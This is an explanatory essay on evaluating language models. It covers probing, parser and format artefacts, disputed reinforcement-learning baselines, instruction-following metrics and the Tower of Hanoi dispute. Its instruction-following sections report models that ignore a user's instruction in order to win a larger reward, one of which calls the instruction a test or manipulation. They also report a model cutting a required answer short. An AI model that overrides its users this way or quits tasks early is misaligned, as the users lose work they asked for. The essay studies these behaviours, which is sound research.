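When a model does well on a test, researchers often ask whether it memorized the answers or used a shortcut. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, the philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue that researchers rarely question a model's failures as closely. They call this habit auxiliary oversight and consider it a bias toward human standards, because what is trivial for a person may not be trivial for a model. They also describe a second bias, which is dismissing a model's success only because it solved the problem differently from a person.

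One example concerns sentences with clauses nested inside one another. People did better than models at making the verbs agree with their subjects, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When the psychologist Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

Other cases are harder to settle. Models that could solve analogies between strings of letters did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell took this to mean that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and his colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which models do badly. If the models solved the puzzles when allowed to run a short program to count, that would support Webb. But someone who considers tracking positions part of the analogy could still say that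 the program did some of the reasoning.

Millière and Rathkopf also point to causes of failure inside the model. It may have too little computation available before it must answer, or memorized answers may interfere with a general method it has learned.

Researchers can find some unusual demand in almost any test, so they risk explaining away every failure this way. The explanation is convincing only if they name the demand in advance and the model succeeds when they remove that demand alone. Millière and Rathkopf agree that the question is empirical and think the most direct way to answer it is to look inside the model.

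### Training a classifier on a model's activations

As a model reads a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Probing means training a simple classifier, the probe, to predict some property of the text from these numbers. For grammar, a researcher runs many labelled sentences through the model, records the activations at the last word of each and fits the formula

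ŷ = g(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, b is a constant and g turns the result into a probability that the sentence is grammatical. The language model doesn't change. The researcher then tests the probe on new sentences. If the probe does well, the activations contain information about grammar in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

A probe might also succeed by exploiting quirks of the dataset. To allow for this, He, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, trained a second probe on random numbers, with one fixed list for each sentence. Their corrected score is equivalent to

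corrected score = probe score × 2 × (1 − random-number score)

If the second probe scores 0.5, which is chance, the correction changes nothing. If it scores 0.6, a probe score of 0.90 falls to 0.72.

He and colleagues tested Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B and Qwen-7B, each before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a model into a chatbot. On syntax, the probes averaged 97%, against 56.1% for judgement prompts. Instruction tuning hardly changed the probe results but improved the answers to judgement prompts about grammar, so the gap between the two methods narrowed. On questions of meaning, such as whether a helmet or a cap can absorb shocks, the gap changed little. He and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning improves performance much more than competence. Their evidence comes only from models with 7 billion or 8 billion parameters.

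Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, looked for a similar gap between what models encode about a user's request and what they can state about it. They sorted requests by whether they need outside information, whether they need calculation or other processing, and whether they change something in the world, as booking a flight does. Across four models, probes trained on 1,600 requests got all three labels right for 92.5% to 94.8% of 920 new ones. When the same models had to state the labels, after reading the definitions and four examples, they got only 54% to 69% right.

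But a simple classifier that never saw the models' activations, and only counted words and word pairs in the requests, got 83% right. It also beat the models' own answers by a wide margin. Much of the probes' advantage over prompting may therefore come from the 1,600 labelled examples, which taught them exactly how the researchers draw the lines. (For instance, "find a hotel" doesn't count as changing anything, even if the user means to book one.)

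The activations do seem to contain information beyond word counts. On 220 requests with misleading wording, such as a question about a report titled "Current Stock" that already contains the answer, the probes got 58% to 62% right and the word-counting classifier got 39%.

### Information that a model may not use

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. The request contains all the information needed to label it, and a model could carry much of that information without it affecting the output. Millière and Rathkopf acknowledge that researchers can find features in a network that contribute little to what it does.

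To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers must change the activations and check whether the output changes. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a method by Yanai Elazar and colleagues, who used a probe to locate the information, removed it and measured how much the model's performance fell. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) applied a similar test to a probe for true and false statements. Disabling features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed the model's output up to 27% of the time. Disabling the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed it 6% of the time, compared with 1% for random features.

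Kouwenhoven and colleagues ran a test of this kind on a chat-trained OLMo 2 model. They measured how its activations differed between "thinks" and "goes to get", then added that difference to its activations while it read new stories with "goes to get". Its accuracy rose on false beliefs and fell on true ones, as if the stories had said "thinks". This is much better evidence of what causes the model's answers than a probe alone.

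Probes can also miss information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects and found that replacing some activations changed the model's answer, even though a probe recovered little about the count from them.

He et al. suggest that probing could serve as a ground truth for linguistic competence. That goes too far if competence means what a model can do under some stated conditions, because in a probing experiment the model and a trained classifier produce the answer together. A more modest use of probing is to explain particular failures. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the correct value in 73.9% of the cases where the model had given the wrong one. Such a result is a good reason to look for conditions under which the model answers correctly on its own.

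### Short answers and open models

Comparing probabilities works best when there are two short candidates and only one is right. A programming task that takes an agent several hours has very many acceptable solutions, and the probability of any one of them is tiny and depends heavily on its wording. The agent's later steps also depend on the results of its earlier ones.

Even if a researcher could list the right and wrong choice at every step, comparing their probabilities would reveal little about whether the model can complete the whole task. Suppose a task has 50 steps, and the model chooses correctly at each one with a probability of 0.98. It gives the right choice the higher probability every time, so it would pass all 50 comparisons, but it would finish the task without a mistake only about 36% of the time. Probes are also hard to apply to whole tasks, because a probe needs a label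 for a particular point in the text, and "will manage the whole project" is hard to tie to any one point. Models that reason at length before answering are a problem too, because an answer's probability may be very different before and after the reasoning.

The methods also differ in the access they need. Anyone who can send a model text can use a judgement prompt. Comparing sentences requires the model's probabilities for text the researcher chooses, which many commercial services don't provide. Hu and Levy left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 for this reason, and OpenAI withdrew the necessary function from another model before their paper was accepted. Probing and changing activations require access to the model's internal computations, which outsiders normally have only for open-weight models.

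Only the developers of closed models, and people they give access to, can run these tests on them. The open models in recent studies are mostly small. The largest that Pasternak tested had 35 billion parameters, and the largest that Choo and colleagues probed had 9 billion. Hu and Frank's results suggest that simple judgement prompts hide less knowledge in stronger models, but nobody can confirm this for the strongest closed models just by prompting them.

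## Answer formats and the programs that read them

A required answer format is a task demand too, and it can lower a score in two ways. The model may write a correct answer that the scorer can't read, like the "thirteen boxes" that earned no mark because the scorer searched only for a numeral. Or the format may change the answer itself. A model that has to give its final number before doing any working may write 12, when it would have reached 13 with room to work.

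An evaluator can find out which has happened by giving the output to a careful reader who accepts any wording. The reader can recover the 13 from "thirteen boxes" but not from a form that contains only 12.

### A score of zero

*Procedural-Skill SFT Across Capacity Tiers* (Strozzi, 2026) studied whether further training on worked examples helps small models follow written procedures. The test had 200 reasoning tasks on topics such as logical fallacies, cognitive biases and spatial relations. Each model did every task twice, once with a procedure for the relevant skill in its prompt and once without. On 167 of the tasks, a program looked for a line containing "ANSWER:" and the answer. Claude Opus 4.7 judged the other 33, which allowed free-form answers.

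Before the extra training, Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, scored 0 out of 200 both with and without the procedures. Strozzi read some of its outputs and saw sound reasoning that reached the right answer but often didn't end with the expected line. When Strozzi reran the test with Opus judging every answer, the model scored 85% without the procedures and 84% with them.

The missing line doesn't fully explain the zero. Opus judged the 33 free-form tasks in the original scoring too, and a model that gets about 85% of answers right should have passed about 28 of them, so something else probably went wrong in that run.

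After training, the original scoring method gave the model 83.5% without the procedures. Comparing that with the earlier zero would suggest an enormous gain. When Opus graded the answers, the model improved from 85% to 92% without the procedures and from 84% to 98.5% with them.

Strozzi lists three effects that can contribute to a gain when a strict program does the marking. The model may have learned to write the required line, it may reason more reliably when its output has a fixed structure, or it may have learned to apply the procedure. Learning to write the line should raise the scores with and without procedures equally, but training raised the score with procedures by 7.5 points more. Strozzi takes this as evidence that the model learned to use the procedures, but doesn't divide the gain further, because writing in steps may itself make a model check its work. The study also didn't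 train a comparison model on ordinary worked examples, which might have produced the same effect.

Strict scoring also put two models in the wrong order. With the procedures, a trained 2-billion-parameter model scored 82.5% and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, which had no training in this answer format, scored 80%. When Opus judged everything, Haiku scored 98.5% and the small model 91.5%.

### The disputed reinforcement-learning baselines

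A larger dispute of this kind began in 2025. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts many problems, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the rewarded kinds of output more likely. Several papers reported that this training raised mathematics scores even when the rewards carried almost no information. In the best-known case, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 points. Rewards for wrong answers raised it by 24.6 points, and rewards for correct answers raised it by 28.8.

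Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) challenged these results in an essay, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*. They compared the scores that seven popular papers reported for untrained models with scores for the same models in official releases and standardized evaluations. In most of the papers, the reported starting score was far too low. In quite a few cases, the trained model did worse than the untrained model in a proper test. They suggested several causes, including answer formats, poor parsing, unsuitable sampling settings, limits on output length and a lack of worked examples in the prompt.

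In the paper on random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored about 49% before training, but it had scored 64.3% in a standardized evaluation. Training with random rewards raised its score by 21.4 points to about 70%, which is only 6 points above 64.3%. Rewarding the answer format alone raised it by 16.4 points, but this gain would shrink to about 1 point if measured from the higher baseline.

These subtractions aren't quite fair, because a better test procedure might have raised the trained model's score too. When a reader made this objection, the essay's reply was that retesting all the models in the same way would be ideal, but the papers' trained models had not been released. The reply then made the narrower point that a higher score after training is not enough to show better reasoning if a change of settings can raise the score as well.

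One of the seven papers, *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), includes its own checks for format effects. The researchers trained the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem. They also trained a copy with a reward just for putting an answer in a "box", a typesetting command that marks the final result. These were the scores on MATH-500.

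| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Score |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 36.0% |
| Untrained, with the training problem and a solution in the prompt | 59.0% |
| Trained with rewards for using the box | 65.4% |
| Trained with rewards for correct answers | 72.8% |

Rewarding the box alone therefore produced 80% of the gain, which supports the essay. But when the researchers used another model to look for the right answer anywhere in the output, the untrained model scored 35.8%, almost exactly the same as with the parser. The parser had not been overlooking correct answers, so training on the format must have changed the answers.

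The paper mentions a likely reason: the untrained model got stuck repeating itself at the end of about 40% of its responses. Training it to box an answer may have taught it to end its responses. If so, the low baseline came mostly from this habit, and a tolerant parser would not have corrected it. The researchers conclude that much, but not all, of the gain came from fixing the format. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) also reports that rewarding a model for being confident produced larger gains than a format reward alone in most comparisons.

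The random rewards remain unexplained. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer competition, and that other model families improved little or got worse. One possible cause is memorization. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Another is that the training algorithm strengthens a habit of reasoning in computer code that these models already had. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes a third group of researchers, who attribute the gains partly to faults in the evaluations and found that random rewards did not reliably help. (Whether this kind of training can add ability at all is a separate question.)

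### Scoring the same outputs twice

The 2025 essay compared scores from different test runs. Lyu's *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) made a cleaner comparison by scoring the same outputs with several programs, using models whose versions from before and after reinforcement learning were both public.

On one school science question, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B ended its answer with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", while the trained version put the letter B in a box. Both were correct, but a program that reads only boxed answers marks the untrained model wrong. The table shows how much training appeared to improve the model on 500 such questions from ARC-Challenge.

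| Program | Where it looks for the answer | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| MATH and Open-Reasoner-Zero | In the box only | +30.6 points |
| Lyu's own | In the box or in a clear statement in the text | +9.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math | In the box, then for a letter in the text | +1.0 point |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | On a line starting "Answer:" | −1.8 points |

Lyu then combined results from four pairs of untrained and trained 7-billion-parameter models on three multiple-choice tests. The average gain was 22.5 points when programs from public code read the responses and 4.0 points when Lyu's program did. By that measure, 82% of the reported gain came from a change in where the models wrote their answers. When language models read the responses instead, the figure was 77%.

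The result didn't hold for a 32-billion-parameter pair trained by another method. The share was only 2.1%, because the untrained model already boxed nearly all its answers when asked to. One such pair isn't enough to tell whether the difference came from size, the training method or the original model.

It doesn't settle the argument about mathematics either. On MATH-500 and a set of school word problems, both the untrained and the trained models boxed at least 96% of their readable answers, so a program that reads only boxed answers missed very few. Lyu also used different prompts from the published evaluations, so the 82% doesn't estimate the error in those evaluations. But of 17 comparable multiple-choice results in recent releases, 13 came from programs that extract an answer from text, so the same error is possible in those 13.

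### When the format changes the answer

The clearest evidence that a format can affect the answer itself comes from testing models with and without the format. *The Format Tax* found an average loss of a few points. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) found much larger losses for some models and none for others.

The main test used 100 of the hardest problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. One prompt asked the model to think step by step. Another asked for JSON, with fields for understanding the problem, the known values, the approach, the worked steps and the final answer. Because the JSON prompt was also much longer, Fan added a third prompt that asked for the same analysis in ordinary prose. The results are averages over three runs.

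| Model | Step by step | Detailed prose | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Sonnet and Haiku scored almost equally when they could write freely, but Haiku lost 36 points under JSON and Sonnet lost less than one. The longer instructions accounted for 8 points of Haiku's loss. XML lowered scores nearly as much as JSON. On easier school problems, no format made a significant difference to any model.

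Haiku's result is weaker evidence about reasoning than it looks, because much of its loss came from responses cut off by the output limit. A higher limit might have saved many of them. GPT-4o-mini's result is stronger evidence, because it still lost 28 points with a limit four times as high and every response completed.

Fan explains the losses by a lack of "spare capacity", meaning that a model already close to its limit on a problem can't also manage a complicated format. This fits the results on the easy problems, where every model had capacity to spare. But Haiku and Sonnet did equally well without the format, so free-form accuracy doesn't show which of them has more to spare, as Fan acknowledges. If the only evidence of a model's spare capacity is that it copes with JSON, spare capacity can't explain why it copes. Capacity has to be measured separately, just as difficulty has to be defined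 independently of the model's own results.

Other research is divided on whether format has an effect. Fan cites a causal analysis by Yuan and colleagues that found none in 43 of 48 scenarios, and attributes such results to tests that were too easy. To check whether format affects stronger models, Fan tested Claude Opus 4.7 on problems from AIME, a harder competition, and its accuracy fell from 96.2% to 91.0% when the format changed. The difference was seven problems out of 133, which suggests an effect but doesn't establish its size.

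Multiple-choice questions may cause a similar problem. *Intention Collapse* (Vera, 2026) tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Asking them to think step by step greatly improved their written answers to school mathematics problems, but lowered all three models' scores on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice test. In one model, a probe could still predict fairly well from the activations whether the answer would be right. Vera suggests that useful information inside a model doesn't always lead to a clear final choice. Lyu's programs disagreed by more than 30 points on the same test, so it would be worth checking how much of such a drop comes from the way programs read the answers.

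### Remedies and their errors

The easiest remedy is a more tolerant parser, but this can introduce other grading errors. A program that takes the last number in the response will read "The school must buy 13 boxes, which leaves 6 pencils over" as an answer of 6 and mark it wrong. A program that looks for the correct number anywhere in the response will give a mark to one that offers both 12 and 13 without choosing between them.

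Lyu's program avoids much of this by accepting only a clearly stated answer. When it finds none, it counts the item as wrong, so it can't raise a model's accuracy by skipping hard questions. But it missed many answers in which the untrained Qwen2.5-7B had written out the whole option on its own line. In a trial with a Llama model, the measured score fell 19 points after training because the trained model had started putting its answers in places the program didn't check.

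A language model can read far more kinds of answer, but it may misjudge them. Strozzi's main judge, Opus 4.7, had also written the test tasks and training examples, so it might have favoured answers in its own style. A second judge from another company, GPT-5.4, agreed with at least 93% of its verdicts for every model tested. Agreement was lowest on the untrained Qwen3.5-4B, which had scored zero. With the procedures, it scored 80.5% according to GPT-5.4 and 84% according to Opus.

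Lyu reduced the risk of bias by separating reading from marking. The language models saw the question and one response, but not the correct answer or the name of the model that wrote the response. They reported only the option given in the response. They agreed with Lyu's program on 98.6% of the responses in which the program found an answer. In about a tenth of all responses, they found an answer and the program did not. No person checked their readings, so errors that all the language models shared would have gone unnoticed.

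Constrained decoding, in which software blocks any text that would break the format, produces far fewer unreadable answers. But *The Format Tax* found that it also reduced accuracy more than asking for the format did. A related setting in commercial services forces the model to reply by calling a function, which means filling in the inputs of a program. This setting reduced GPT-4o-mini's accuracy in Fan's test from 60% to 10%, because the model sent its answer without any working. When it could choose whether to call the function, it scored 57%.

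It is better to let the model reason freely and then put the result into the required format. In Fan's test, this raised Haiku's score from 54.3% to 82.0%, compared with 89.0% when no format was required. But GPT-4o scored higher this way (58.3%) than when it wrote freely (53.0%). The two-stage prompt can evidently help a model solve the problem, so the score no longer reflects the original test conditions.

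The last remedy is to report compliance beside accuracy, which means publishing the usable rate from the score decomposition. Lyu recommends that researchers name the program that read the answers, report how often it found an answer in the untrained model's outputs, and rescore the same outputs with a second program. These steps require no more training, but they don't show what the unreadable answers would have scored if the program could have read them.

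For training gains, *Learning on the Job* (2025) offers a way to put a lower limit on the real improvement:

real improvement ≥ final score − (initial score ÷ initial share of well-formed answers)

Model B from the earlier example scored 60% with 75% of its answers usable, and dividing 0.60 by 0.75 gives 0.80. If it scores 90% after training, the apparent gain is 30 points, but the formula guarantees only 10. The calculation needs a strict parser because it assumes that only well-formed answers earn marks. It also assumes that well-formed answers are at least as likely to be correct as the model's answers in general. This second assumption is often reasonable, but it could fail if the required format makes the model reason worse, as seems to have happened with GPT-4o-mini.

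### When a valid answer is part of the task

Some benchmarks deliberately give no credit for a correct idea in an invalid form. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) tests reasoning with rules that have exceptions and arguments that can defeat one another. A model gets full credit only if its output satisfies everything the task specifies, and an answer that the benchmark's program can't parse scores zero.

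In six of the twelve kinds of task, the model must change a set of rules so that, for example, a rejected claim becomes accepted. A program then applies the changes and works out which claims are now accepted. Strictness makes sense here because the task is to produce changes that work, and the claim is still rejected if the program can't apply them.

A strict rule also does little harm if it rarely rejects a correct answer. Deveci and colleagues checked this for the other six kinds of task, in which the model analyses a set of arguments. Among 11,671 failed answers from 20 combinations of model and settings, only six were correct answers in the wrong layout. Most of the failures (82.6%) contained at least one wrong judgement. Strozzi's test also required a particular form, but there the requirement hid many correct answers. Evaluators need to read the failed answers to tell the two cases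 apart.

Even with ArgGYM, scores are hard to compare when one model finishes more of its answers than another. Deveci and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on ArgGYM's tasks and tested it on other benchmarks. Its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose by 5.4 points, but the share of answers cut off by the length limit also fell, from 6.6% to 1.5%. On questions that both the original and trained versions finished, the gain was 1.9 points, which could be due to chance.

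### How much of the problem remains in the strongest models

Recent results suggest that strong models seldom lose marks for breaking a specified format. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 77 everyday tasks, such as comparing products or planning a trip, with instructions for the structure of the output file. Four high-scoring setups, which used Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, failed to deliver a valid file in 1 of 308 runs, compared with 33 of 462 for six cheap setups. Some of these failures were runs in which the agent never wrote a file, so they aren't all formatting errors.

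One lost run in 308 can hardly affect a score. The best two models passed only 54.5% of the tasks, and the leading group lost far more points to claims that its cited web pages didn't support. But Huang and colleagues told the agents what structure to use and repeated runs that timed out or crashed. So the low failure rate may not carry over to a test whose scorer expects something the prompt doesn't make clear, or to one that counts unfinished runs as failures.

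The format still matters for cheaper models. Claude Haiku 5.5 broke it in 9 of its 77 runs and scored zero on each. It passed 19 tasks, or 25%, and would have reached 36% if all nine outputs had been good enough to pass, still well behind the leaders.

The software around a model, called a harness, also affects how often the model loses points for breaking the format. Huang and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna in three harnesses and counted the parts of its work that lost points this way. The rate was 4.5 per hundred parts in Pi, 6.7 in Goose and 8.8 in Qwen Code.

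## Whether a model follows the procedure it is given

A model can format its answer correctly and still not do what the test asked. Suppose a user gives it the pencil problem and asks for twice the correct number of boxes, so the right response is 26. If the model answers 13, it can evidently solve the problem but has mishandled the instruction.

### Asking for twice the answer

Mahdiyeh Farajidizaji and Vatsal Raina used requests like this in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, which pairs a normal instruction with a conflicting one for each item. For arithmetic problems, the conflicting instruction asked for twice the answer. For multiple-choice questions it asked for an incorrect option, and for texts with a positive or negative tone it asked for the opposite label. They then calculated an Instruction-Following Failure Rate (IFFR):

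IFFR = items with the original answer under both instructions ÷ items with the original answer under the normal instruction

The "original answer" is the correct answer to the question as it was before anyone asked for something different. The following invented figures are for two models and 100 arithmetic problems.

| | Model F | Model G |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved under the normal instruction | 80 | 25 |
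| Of those, original answer repeated when asked to double it | 20 | 20 |
| Original answer given to other problems when asked to double it | 2 | 2 |
| IFFR | 20 ÷ 80 = 25% | 20 ÷ 25 = 80% |

Each model gives the original answer to 22 problems when it should give double that answer, so a count of these failures would make the models seem to follow the instruction equally well. But G can solve only 25 of the problems, and it ignores the instruction on 20 of those. The IFFR excludes problems a model can't solve, so that failing to solve a problem doesn't count as following the instruction.

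Farajidizaji and Raina tested five Qwen3.5 models of different sizes. These are the results for RACE-Middle, a set of reading-comprehension questions for schoolchildren, and MultiArith, a set of 180 arithmetic problems.

| Parameters | RACE-Middle, solved normally | RACE-Middle, IFFR | MultiArith, solved normally | MultiArith, IFFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 70.15% | 95.72% | 8.70% | 60.69% |
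| 2 billion | 81.11% | 97.97% | 5.93% | 21.51% |
| 4 billion | 90.62% | 80.74% | 48.33% | 19.91% |
| 9 billion | 92.76% | 25.09% | 78.33% | 5.19% |
| 27 billion | 95.01% | 4.15% | 97.04% | 17.73% |

On RACE-Middle, the smallest model could answer most of the questions, but it almost never gave a wrong answer on request. The largest nearly always did. On MultiArith, the failure rate rose again for the largest model, even though it was much the best at the arithmetic. (The 2-billion-parameter model's rate on MultiArith means little, because it solved only about 11 of the 180 problems.)

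### Misunderstanding or disobedience

The IFFR doesn't distinguish a model that misunderstands an instruction from one that understands it but does something else. Farajidizaji and Raina acknowledge that their measures show when models fail but not why.

The test conditions may have caused some of the failures. The researchers switched off the models' extended thinking, and for multiple-choice questions they took as the answer whichever of the letters A to D the model gave the highest probability as its next output. The model therefore had to find the right option and avoid it without writing out any reasoning. Some of these models might have complied if they had been able to reason in writing first.

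The wording of the instructions also mattered. Each figure is an average over three versions of the instructions. For the 9-billion-parameter model on sentences from financial news, the average IFFR was 57% with a standard deviation of 47 points, which is possible only if the rate was below 7% for one wording and above 80% for another. The model could evidently reverse a label, but whether it did so depended on the phrasing. This looks more like a problem of understanding the instructions than a settled habit of ignoring them.

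A low IFFR doesn't prove that a model followed the instruction either. If the original answer is 13 and the model should now answer 26, the formula doesn't count an answer of 25 as a failure, because it doesn't repeat the 13. On multiple-choice questions, any letter but the original satisfies the instruction, but a model can choose one by luck. A model that responded to the instruction by choosing one of the four letters at random would have an IFFR of 25%, about the same as the 9-billion-parameter model's on RACE-Middle.

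An evaluator could also tell the model that the answer is 13 and ask it to double that, ask it to restate the instruction, and let it reason before it answers. If it passed the first two checks and still answered 13 to the full question, the evaluator would have much stronger evidence that the model understood the instruction and didn't follow it.

### When obeying costs a reward

*The Pushback Paradox* (Bühler, Exler and colleagues, 2026) tests models with an instruction that conflicts with a reward, whereas the IFFR uses one that conflicts with a habit. The model must output "take" or "wait" in each of up to 15 rounds, and the rewards are imaginary marshmallows.

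| | Reward for taking | Reward for waiting to the end | Better choice | User's instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active probe | 1 | 2 | Wait | Take |
| Passive probe | 1 for each round left, so 15 at the start | 3 | Take | Wait |

The active compliance rate, c_A, is the share of trials in which the model takes when told to take. The passive rate, c_P, is the share in which it waits to the end when told to wait. The compliance index κ (kappa) is their average:

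κ = (c_A + c_P) ÷ 2

A model that always obeys scores 1, and a model that always chooses the larger reward scores 0. The test needs both an active and a passive probe, each with an instruction that opposes the better choice, because one probe alone can't distinguish obedience from a preference for the instructed action. A model that always outputs "take" would seem perfectly obedient on the active probe alone. It also outputs "take" on the passive probe, where it is told not to, so its index falls to 0.5.

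Bühler and colleagues ran each probe 20 times on twelve models. Seven models mostly obeyed the instruction in both probes, and their explanations nearly always mentioned it. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5-mini mostly chose the larger reward in both. In 11 of its 20 trials on the passive probe, Opus 4.6 described the instruction as a test or an attempt at manipulation.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 waited in every trial of both probes. Bühler and colleagues conclude that a user can stop these two models but can't exploit them. That may be right, but a model that always waits, regardless of rewards or instructions, would produce the same results. Trials with the same rewards but no instruction would show which explanation is right, because a model that responds to the reward should then take in the passive probe.

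One low score came from a misunderstanding. Qwen3-30B-A3B took the reward in all 20 active trials but waited to the end in only seven of the 20 passive ones, which gives it an index of 0.675. In the other 13, it waited for 14 rounds and took the reward in the last, explaining that it had waited as instructed and would now receive its three marshmallows. If those trials count as waiting, its index is 1. The researchers could identify the misunderstanding only because they had asked the model to explain each action.

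### Mathematical models that ignore the rules

Both of these designs use instructions that conflict with what a model would otherwise do, but models can also fail to comply when there is no such conflict. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MathIF, which contains 420 mathematics problems ranging from primary-school exercises to competition questions. Each problem comes with one to three rules that a program can check, such as using no commas, writing only in lower case or ending with a particular phrase. The researchers marked the mathematics separately from compliance with the rules.

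Of 23 open models trained for reasoning, Qwen3-14B was the best at following rules, but it followed all of them on only 50.71% of the problems. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B is the clearest example of the gap between solving problems and following rules. It solved 67.62% of the problems when there were rules, slightly more than without them, but followed all the rules on only 15.47% of the problems.

Most of the models solved fewer problems when they also had rules to follow. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's score fell from 59.76% to 36.43%, even though it lost no marks for breaking the rules. Its score with the rules would therefore be a poor estimate of how well it can do mathematics.

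Fu and colleagues argue that improving a model's reasoning makes it worse at following rules. A comparison between models doesn't support this, because the larger Qwen3 models were among the best at both mathematics and following rules, and several of the weakest at mathematics were also among the worst at following rules. Their training experiments are better evidence. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on worked solutions and then by reinforcement learning, which raised its average mathematics score from 13.59% to 32.82% but lowered the share of items on which it followed all the rules from 15.95% to 7.62%. The other three models they trained this way also became slightly less compliant.

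Researchers suspected that long reasoning puts too much text between the rules and the final answer, so they repeated the rules at the end of the reasoning. Qwen3-32B then followed all of them on 59.29% of items, up from 43.81%, but its mathematics score fell from 70.00% to 63.81%. A reminder can't teach a model a skill such as writing in lower case, so many of the earlier failures must have had a cause other than inability.

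### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The rules in MathIF are unrelated to the mathematics. In some tests, though, carrying out a procedure is the whole task, and a failure is harder to interpret. A dispute about this began in June 2025, when researchers at Apple published a study of how reasoning models handle puzzles of increasing size.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested models on four puzzles. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. The models had to write out every move. A simulator checked them all, and a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

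The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, all with extended reasoning. They did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to almost zero. On the Tower of Hanoi the collapse began at seven or eight disks. Near that point the models started to reason less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting a method for solving the puzzle in the prompt made no difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that such models have fundamental limits in reasoning and in following logical steps.

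Within days, Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the results mostly reflected the design of the tests. (Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing.) One objection was that the full list of moves could exceed the output limit, but this applies only to very large puzzles. Lawsen estimates ten tokens, or pieces of text, per move, so a solution for eight disks takes about 2,550 tokens, which is under the limit of 64,000.

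Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the limit and suggests that the models chose to stop early. In another person's replication, a model wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." A model that does this breaks the test's rules because it tends to keep answers short, so its score of zero isn't evidence that it couldn't continue.

But Shojaee and colleagues reply, in a revised version of their paper, that the models made mistakes long before the end, which stopping early can't explain. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40, and with ten disks it came within about the first 100 moves.

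Lawsen was clearly right that some versions of another puzzle, River Crossing, are impossible. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. There is no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. The original study gave models zero for failing to solve these versions.

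Shojaee and colleagues dropped these cases, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks. They maintain that their conclusion stands because models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. But not all models failed there. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions. It had little trouble with two or three pairs in a boat for two, or even with 100 pairs in a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves. The hardest cases were four and five pairs in a boat for three.

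Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, instead of the 32,767 moves. They did very well, though Lawsen acknowledges running too few trials for reliable statistics. The result shows that the models could produce the method, but they may have recalled it rather than worked it out, since programs for this puzzle are probably in their training data. The test also didn't measure whether they could carry out the method themselves.

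### Small errors over many moves

Performance can collapse suddenly without a sudden loss of ability, because the chances of getting each move right multiply, as in the earlier example of a 50-step task. The table is based on the assumption that each move is equally likely to be right and that errors are independent.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution at 99% per move | At 99.9% per move |
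|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

At 99% per move, a model solves most five-disk puzzles and practically no ten-disk ones, without ever becoming worse at choosing a move.

Shojaee and colleagues tested one version of this explanation. Language models normally pick each piece of output partly at random, so a long answer gives them many chances to pick badly. When the researchers made DeepSeek-R1 always pick the most probable next piece, its accuracy still collapsed. This rules out random picking as the main cause, but the most probable piece can itself be wrong.

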